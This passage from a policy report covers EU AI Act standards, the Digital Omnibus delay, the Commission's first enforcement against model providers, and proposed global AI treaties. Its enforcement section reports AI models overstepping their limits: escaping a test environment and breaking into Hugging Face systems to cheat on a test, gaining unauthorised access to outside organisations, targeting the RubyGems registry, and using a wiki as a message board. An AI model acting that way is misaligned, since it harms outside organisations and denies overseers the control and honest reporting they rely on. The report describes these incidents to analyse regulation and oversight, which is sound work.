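Terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" give engineers little guidance. The EU leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. A system that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Following an official standard is also the only way for a maker of biometric systems to avoid assessment by a notified body.

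The standards bodies were already behind schedule in April 2025, when they told Kroet that they would probably finish in 2026 (*EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). The procedure causes part of the delay. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry among national members, then a formal vote, and then a review by the Commission. In October 2025 the bodies decided to skip the vote for drafts that did well in the enquiry and to leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The subject probably also contributes to the delay, because engineers have much less experience specifying when a hiring tool respects a person's rights than testing whether a lift cable will hold.

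CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it took legal effect on 14 October. The standard is one of a planned set. It covers how the Lisbon firm should organise its compliance work but does not set a limit on how biased a ranking may be.

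Whoever writes that part will in practice decide how much protection applicants get. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent the standards process is and how well it includes different interests. Dropping a vote to speed up the process strengthens that concern.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Had the duties applied from August 2026, providers would have had to comply without standards and, in some countries, without a regulator to consult.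 The Commission also presented the law as part of a wider effort to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive, according to Finance Connect's *EU agrees simplified AI rules to boost innovation and competitiveness* (2026).

In March 2026, the European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its members wrote fixed dates into the text so that companies could plan, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports.

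The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching safety requirements to that law by August 2028. For medical devices and other regulated products, the Commission can waive individual AI Act duties where the product law already gives equal protection.

One argument against the delay is that job applicants, borrowers and asylum seekers, whom the rules were meant to protect, will wait 16 months longer for these safeguards, although data-protection and discrimination law still covers them. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* calls the deal the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation and attributes the machinery change to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the law as a broad pause, since other parts of the Act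 already apply.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the months lost. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. If the Lisbon firm sold its first copy in November 2027, it could go on selling an unchanged version for years, and its private customers would be exempt as well. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design. Few AI products stay the same for long, so the exemption may end quickly, but that depends on how strictly regulators interpret "significant change".

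Some relief was reasonable when technical work ran late, because a duty that nobody can interpret protects few people. But Article 41 of the Act already lets the Commission write its own common specifications when standards miss their deadline and none is likely within a reasonable time. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of compliance as following the standards. States that want a treaty to rely on technical standards would need a similar fallback, and the willingness to use it, to keep late standards from delaying the treaty.

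### Product-safety law as a basis for coordination

This part of the Act is easy for other countries to work with because it resembles the rules for selling lifts or pacemakers. Exporters already know about technical files, assessment bodies and conformity marks. Article 39 allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in Seoul could certify the AI in a Korean medical device for sale in Europe, and the manufacturer would not need a second assessment. European standards should take account of existing international standards that are consistent with EU values. Governments could then align many of their rules by referring to the same standard, without a new treaty.

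This is likely to work better for some uses than others. Governments have similar ideas about what makes a medical device safe but disagree about how far police and border guards should rely on AI. A shared standard for police software would have to settle that disagreement or avoid it.

Rival states could accept such rules without giving up much, and for the same reason the rules would do little to slow a race for capability. Training a model is not a listed use, so a developer could train the most powerful model in the world without taking on any high-risk duties. The rules would put some indirect pressure on the developer, because a firm that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access it needs. That adds to what model providers must already tell such firms, but it would not limit a model's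 abilities.

The rules could do more about a race to deploy, in which companies hand important decisions to AI before they can supervise it. An electricity company that uses AI for safety functions on its grid will need staff who can overrule it and shut it down, however fast its competitors automate. If other countries required the same, operators everywhere would have a better chance of containing a system that began acting against their intentions. An international agreement that copied the Act's exclusions would not cover military systems.

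## How the EU has enforced its rules on AI models

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. By 6 December it had sent many of them questions, but it had not announced a fine, an order to change a model or an evaluation of its own. The duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so most of the evidence on how the Act is enforced comes from these four months.

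### The powers and how they escalate

Four articles set out what the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can do to a model provider.

| Article | Power | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | None announced |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
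| 101 | Fine a provider | None announced |

The Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's answers leave doubts, as Christoph explains, or when the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Panel members can carry out the evaluation, and the Commission can demand access to the model's source code, or to the model through a programming interface.

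Before ordering any measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end a case by offering remedies, without a formal finding that it broke the rules. Such a settlement could remove a danger within weeks, but other developers would learn less from it than from a ruling on what the law requires.

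The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €50 billion:

0.03 × €50 billion = €1.5 billion

The €15 million figure matters only for firms with a turnover below €500 million. The EU can also fine a provider for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request or for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

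The ceiling is lower than the 4% in EU data-protection law and the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For the €50 billion firm, it equals about eleven days of sales. A company that expected to earn more than that by launching ahead of a rival might accept the fine, especially if it doubted that the Commission would impose the maximum. The fine is even less of a deterrent for a fast-growing company. If the same firm had quadrupled its turnover in a year, the Commission would calculate the ceiling from the earlier €12.5 billion, and the fine could not exceed €375 million. An order to leave the EU market would probably worry such a company more.

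### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, supports that date. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, she said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

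Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said they included some developers of the most advanced models, but not every provider, because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some of them. The safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the AI Office had also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

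The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored earlier informal questions. A missing summary is one of the few breaches an official can detect from a company's website, so it could make a simple first case. However, providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one.

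If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

The August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. It had some reason to start with the firms it knew least about, since informal dialogue with the others is quicker and less adversarial. But the Act allows fines for misleading answers to formal requests, not for misleading statements in informal talks. For several weeks, then, the Commission may have had less assurance of accurate information from the two companies whose models had caused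 the most alarm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and the AI Office. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

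These events were close to what the rules on systemic risk are meant to prevent. Yet lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On a plain reading, a company that tests an unreleased model in its own laboratory has no obligations to the AI Office for what happens during the test.

The opposing argument is that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release, and that the Commission applies this duty throughout the model's lifecycle. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

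Both readings cause problems. If the exemption covers every internal test, the word "development" in Article 55 has very little effect, and the rules don't cover the period when a developer knows least about its new model. If the lifecycle duty covers every test, the exemption gives the largest developers almost no protection, although it would still protect a university that never sells a model. A court could compromise, for instance by letting the AI Office wait until a model is on sale and then examine how the provider handled early risks, but this would still leave out a model that a company used only inside its own laboratories.

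Whether the exemption applies may also depend on the facts of each incident. One of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test took place, the exemption would be hard to invoke for it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The models reached real systems, but OpenAI had not planned to test them there and could reasonably argue that their escape was not such a test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that the duty to report may not cover future incidents.

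### Incidents that came to light in other ways

OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office showed that the reporting duty can work, but events in September showed how much it depends on the company. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

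A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission had confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI reported it, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not.

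The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the requirement fairly narrowly. The AI Office's examples, such as the theft of a model's parameters, mostly concern harm to the developer's systems, and an agent that misuses someone else's website fits them less well. A company could therefore believe in good faith that it does not have to report such an incident. It could also choose not to report it to keep useful information from regulators and, if the report leaked, from competitors.

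The AI Office has opened other channels, including a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. Outsiders uncovered the RubyGems case, so these channels may matter as much as companies' reports on themselves.

### From a warning to a possible investigation

On the day the RubyGems story broke, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised recall in connection with particular incidents. Cornelißen still thinks a recall is unlikely, but adds that American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had already shown how quickly a government can make a model unavailable.

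ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The testing gave European officials some direct knowledge of the models, but the Commission has not presented it as an evaluation under Article 92. On 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel also discussed self-improving AI and whether outsiders can still monitor what models do.

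OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but officials judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. According to a report summarised by Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

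On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Staff and political pressure

Published counts of the people who supervise frontier models differ slightly. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. The same week, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

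The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The scientific panel adds expertise, but most of its members work in academia, and few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. That seems sensible for a small team, although it would leave less time for complaints about other companies.

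Member states have been slow to set up national authorities, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Their slowness has little effect on enforcement of the rules on AI models because the Commission supervises model providers itself. It will matter more when national inspectors have to check hiring tools and credit scores.

Critics have mostly pressed the Commission to do more. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in July that Europe had said nothing about the Hugging Face incident. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility depended on its willingness to impose penalties. Touzet, whose organisation helped to write that letter, expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape the regime for years. A second open letter, which Uuk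 summarised in November, asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also asked them to check what providers declare, such as their use of compute, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

The EU also faces pressure from the United States not to fine American companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response. Nobody has shown that this pressure has slowed the AI Office, which describes its approach as "constructive dialogue". But any commissioner who signs a decision to impose such a fine will have to consider it.

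### How much four months can show

The absence of fines is weak evidence that the Commission is timid. Christoph recounts that it opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's duties taking effect, and that none of its early cases under that Act led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will be moving at a similar pace with fewer staff. Officials used their weakest power within three weeks and pressed for more when voluntary documents fell short.

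It is much harder to tell whether enforcement has made any developer more careful. In mid-September, just after the Commission issued its warnings, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, and the heads of several leading laboratories agreed to step up their safety work. But current and former employees were also speaking out, security researchers were publishing embarrassing findings, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for the laboratories to coordinate. Any of these could explain the changes. Later that month OpenAI was also sued over the Hugging Face break-in, in a case it says has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Later changes will therefore be no easier to attribute to the Commission.

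No provider is publicly known to have delayed a launch, or spent longer containing a model during tests, because the AI Office objected and its rivals faced the same demand. Such a case would be better evidence that the Act restrains a race between developers. A formal investigation might produce one, and it would also force the Commission to argue openly that the Act covers what developers do inside their laboratories. If a company challenged that view, the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide, probably after developers had replaced the models in question several times.

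## What proposed global agreements would contain

Under the AI Act, the provider of a frontier model decides how much risk is acceptable. Most proposed global agreements would move that decision to governments or an international body. Researchers and campaigners wrote nearly all of these proposals, and no state has signed one. The mildest would commit governments to a few principles, while the strictest would stop the training of new frontier models, possibly for decades.

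### CIGI's framework convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that states first agree on three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, reducing its global risks, and making decisions about its future that the people affected can accept as legitimate. The convention would set out principles and establish a conference of the parties, a regular meeting at which member states negotiate protocols. They recommend leaving other institutions to those protocols so that disputes over those institutions do not delay the first signatures.

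The paper sketches nine possible protocols. Three deal with benefits: access to safe AI, its use for public goods such as vaccines, and a fairer division of the income it generates. Four deal with risks: threats to public safety, concentration of power, mass persuasion and military use. The last two cover how humanity should make decisions about future systems, including AI that might be sentient. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating the public-safety protocol early because a catastrophe could come soon and every state has an interest in preventing one.

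Under that protocol, a state could not let anyone under its effective control develop or use a system that posed an unacceptable global risk, unless the international community had authorised it. The state would also have to enforce common standards on its developers and allow monitoring of AI facilities. Unlike the AI Act, the suggested wording has no military exception. The restrictions on a system would depend on its assessed risk:

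- Negligible risk: no common rules.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until better safeguards exist.

The paper does not put numbers on these tiers, but it cites nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet reliably calculate such a figure for an AI model, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. If experts put a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at between one in a million and one in 1,000, regulators would use one in 1,000, ten times the nuclear limit. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better risk research,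 since a narrower range could move their model into a lower tier. But a single pessimistic estimate could block a useful model, so governments would probably argue about which estimates count as reasonable.

Five bodies would run the system. A council of states would set the tiers and decide on sanctions, a commission would assess the science, an agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would handle disputes. The fifth body is the joint laboratory. The paper leaves open how the council would vote, which a government would want to know before giving up control of its best models.

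A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, aiming to eventually include every country. Its strictness would depend on whether control techniques kept pace with AI capabilities. If AI advanced slowly and control techniques improved, national rules would be enough for most systems. If capabilities outpaced control, members would have to keep computing power from non-members, and even the joint laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models it could.

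### Treaties that would stop training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes its own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Public examiners with access to a model's inner workings would test models above it at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers used. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too, and it could work only if the United States and China joined.

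A conditional halt would restrict developers less than a general one because those that satisfied the examiners could carry on. But it depends on good tests, and the British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model without a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that having the ability does not necessarily make a model dangerous. For instance, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. He would prefer tests that settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial with novices.

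While tests remain this uncertain, most cases may depend on who bears the burden of proof. The institutes could stop few models if they had to prove danger, but developers might never succeed if they had to prove safety. The Conditional Treaty leans towards the stricter rule of putting the burden on developers, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable.

Rival states would also have to trust each other's examiners, because an institute may be able to look inside only the models built in its own country. China would then depend on an American institute to judge American models, and vice versa.

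Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, do not expect tests to give enough warning. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the approximation used earlier for training compute, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach the ban threshold at about 11 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model in that example would use more than six times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

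A cap on compute weakens over time because developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, matching a model that took 10²⁴ operations would therefore take:

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ operations

This falls to 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, or after about 4.2 years, and anyone could then build such a model without approval. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

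The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and about two years to reach the banned level. The chip limit would therefore do much more to stop large training runs than small ones.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

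This proposal would restrain racing more than any other, but it would also require the greatest sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful capabilities, ending the American lead and imposing losses on industry and financial markets. They think these losses are worth accepting even if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%. A government that put the chance at one in a million would probably reject the proposal.

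The design may already need revision. Scher and colleagues focused on training because they hoped to stop training before anyone built a system that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Once such a system existed, controls on training would not be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on running models. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

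Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a ban before MIRI's researchers did, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The proposed threshold is only 10²¹ operations, and treaty members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, is instead an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do and on ways to enforce the bans. It leaves the drafting to governments, but its suggested examples include AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human permission. Villalobos and Maas would put red lines into a framework convention, and one of their candidates is highly advanced AI capable of longer-range planning. The wording of such bans can become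 outdated as quickly as a compute threshold. AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now ordinary commercial products, so a loosely worded ban on long-range planning would outlaw much of the industry.

### Designs built around an institution

Many proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. States approved its statute in 1956, and the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty expanded its role. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported a similar body for AI, and the campaign group PauseAI has proposed a treaty to create an international AI safety agency. Under this model, states would let outside inspectors check what their laboratories were doing. The inspectors could expose a violation, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

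Other proposals resemble CERN, the physics laboratory that its member states fund together. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the same monopoly above 10²³ operations and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. States that build the riskiest systems together have no reason to race each other, and a well-funded laboratory could attract talented researchers who would otherwise join companies. However, a joint laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could, so the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not exempt such laboratories from its tests.

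*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization to certify states that hold their own developers to international standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* names the UN's aviation and maritime organisations among its models.

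The ban would cover more than the AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models on the European market. If a carmaker in a certified country used steering software built on a model from an uncertified one, other certified countries would have to refuse the car. The ban could put heavy pressure on governments. The organisation would only need to check regulators, because each state would supervise its own companies. But customs officers would struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car door. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrain a military race.

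### Two compacts from 2026

In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched a plan for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of human control. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes a set of minimum safeguards with no central regulator. According to ICT4Peace, the Strategic Foresight Group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested that countries treat models above 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations as high-risk and keep a common register of dangerous incidents.

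The plan's most original part concerns states that buy AI. Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) points out that laws aimed at developers depend on the few countries where those developers work. An importing state can set its own conditions, such as safety certificates or insurance, before it lets a system into its market or public services. Brazil or South Africa could do this without having a frontier laboratory, and developers would find it harder to ignore several importers acting together.

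Supporters of the compact argue that the major powers are already moving in the same direction. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* cites new laws in Brazil and South Korea, frontier-risk frameworks in China and the United Arab Emirates, and a US announcement in May of a protocol with China to keep advanced models away from terrorists. These signs are encouraging, but governments that adopt similar rules at home have not promised one another to keep them. Keeping models from terrorists also would not require the United States or China to slow its laboratories.

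Britain's proposal, the Manchester Compact, is less detailed but is backed by Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the public should have reason to trust that AI does good. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

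The announcement contains no compute threshold or penalties, which makes it easier to sign. The institute's standards may later supply some of the detail. Burnham has said that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Yet Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will be asking other countries for safeguards that it has not yet made law.

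The G20 may also resist. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in September its members backed an American approach that favors existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. Independent checks by existing institutes might fit that position, but a new international inspectorate would not.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who joins | What triggers a duty | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to violators | What joiners gain |
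|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention and safety protocol of Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A core group, later every state | A system's assessed risk | Development outside a joint laboratory; the riskiest systems everywhere | An international agency, with scientific advice | The council can apply sanctions | A share of AI's benefits and a say in decisions |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, from *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Must include the United States and China | A compute threshold, then test results | Further development of models with unacceptable risk | Public institutes and private auditors | Member states must enforce the pause; penalties open | Possibly trade access and shared benefits |
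| Superintelligence treaty of Scher and colleagues | The United States and China first, then all others | 10²² operations for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Training, chips and research | A technical body and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| State certification, from Trager and colleagues | Any state that meets the standards | Civilian AI development; licences above 10²⁴ operations | Unlicensed training and trade with uncertified states | An international body that checks governments | Loss of certification and of export markets | Access to certified markets |
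| Global Compact, from Strategic Foresight Group | Developing and importing states | Extreme risks; 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations suggested | Deployment without agreed safeguards | National authorities | Importing states can refuse the system | Bargaining power and shared incident data |
| Manchester Compact, from the Prime Minister's Office | G20 members | Not yet set | AI that humans cannot control | Independent experts | None announced | Help from Britain's AI Security Institute |

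The thresholds in these and similar proposals range a millionfold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ operations, because they serve different purposes. Low thresholds are meant to keep the world below a dangerous level of capability, while high ones select the few largest models for closer attention and leave most developers unaffected. An agreement to adopt a compute threshold would therefore settle little until negotiators also agreed on its purpose.

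### One model under two agreements

Suppose an American company is training the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a run that will take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Halfway through, a test shows that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

If the Conditional AI Safety Treaty set its threshold below the model's size, American public examiners would run the test at a scheduled point in training. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the US government would have to make the company pause. The company could remove hazardous biology from the training data, add safeguards and present a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now below a set limit. If it convinced the examiners, training would resume. China would hear about the decision but would have to trust the examiners' judgment that the model was safe.

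Under the safety protocol of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the company would already hold a licence, on the assumption that the risk was manageable. If the test result moved the model up a tier, the company would have to stop, and only the joint laboratory could continue the work, provided the council thought the benefits justified it. In the top tier, the laboratory would have to stop too.

A company could therefore lose a very expensive model because of one test, and the paper does not say whether anyone would compensate it. That gives the company a reason not to look hard for dangerous abilities, so outsiders would have to do the testing. The protocol could still help with rivals, because Chinese scientists at the joint laboratory could examine the model themselves. But this would also give more people access to a system that can help make a pathogen.

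### Whether a framework convention suits AI

Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention but take seriously the objection that it could be too slow. States often choose this kind of treaty because they are deadlocked, and the deadlock can continue when they try to write the protocols. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect eleven years after the climate convention, although the ozone convention's protocol followed after only four months. Governments may also treat a vague initial obligation as all they have to do. For AI, a decade's delay could leave the convention without specific rules until long after the systems it was meant to govern had appeared.

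Against this, they argue that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. In 2024 they also feared that countries would split between a light safety agreement among America's allies and a rival agreement, led by China, that promised poorer countries more of the benefits. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization looks like a step towards the rival agreement. One broad convention could include both camps, since it would offer each something it wanted.

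The proposed hybrid convention is meant to reduce the delay by setting firm duties where states agree. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and give some body the power to check compliance from the start. If states will not accept full verification, the conference of the parties could develop a basic system without waiting for a protocol. These changes would help with delay caused by a lack of structure, but they would do little about a government that does not want to be bound. Even with a deadline for negotiating a protocol, such a government could refuse to ratify it.

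Scher and colleagues also propose building up in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Others would set treaties aside for now and strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary codes. The Manchester Compact is closest to that approach, and it could be ready sooner than any treaty described here.

### Who would hold the power

A body strong enough to stop the most powerful companies could abuse its strength. Under the superintelligence treaty, governments would track researchers and monitor data centres, and two states would control the treaty's council. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect a company to build a superintelligence and keep control of it. Anyone else would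 be accepting surveillance in return for a doubtful benefit.

A joint laboratory would concentrate power, since whoever directed it would control the world's most capable AI. Cass-Beggs and colleagues divide authority among five bodies and suggest a separate protocol on concentrated power. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids the problem by leaving models with their developers and enforcement with states. The Global Compact has no central authority, which protects national independence but leaves nobody able to order a worldwide halt.

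### What poorer states would get

Poorer countries could see an agreement to limit frontier AI as a way for rich countries to keep the technology for themselves. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. Three of their nine protocols are about access and sharing. They also mention the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. Such promises are easier to obtain before any company has made the money. But if states negotiated the safety protocol first and the protocols on access and sharing stalled, poorer members would have accepted the limits without getting the benefits.

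A country with few AI specialists might fail certification because it lacked a competent regulator, and then lose exports even though none of its companies trained large models. The agency in CIGI's protocol would offer licensing and audits to countries without a qualified body, and regional safety institutes could do similar work under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Trager and colleagues' design would need a similar provision. The Global Compact treats poorer states as customers with bargaining power, which is realistic for Brazil or India but less so for a small country that a developer could ignore.

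### States that refuse to join

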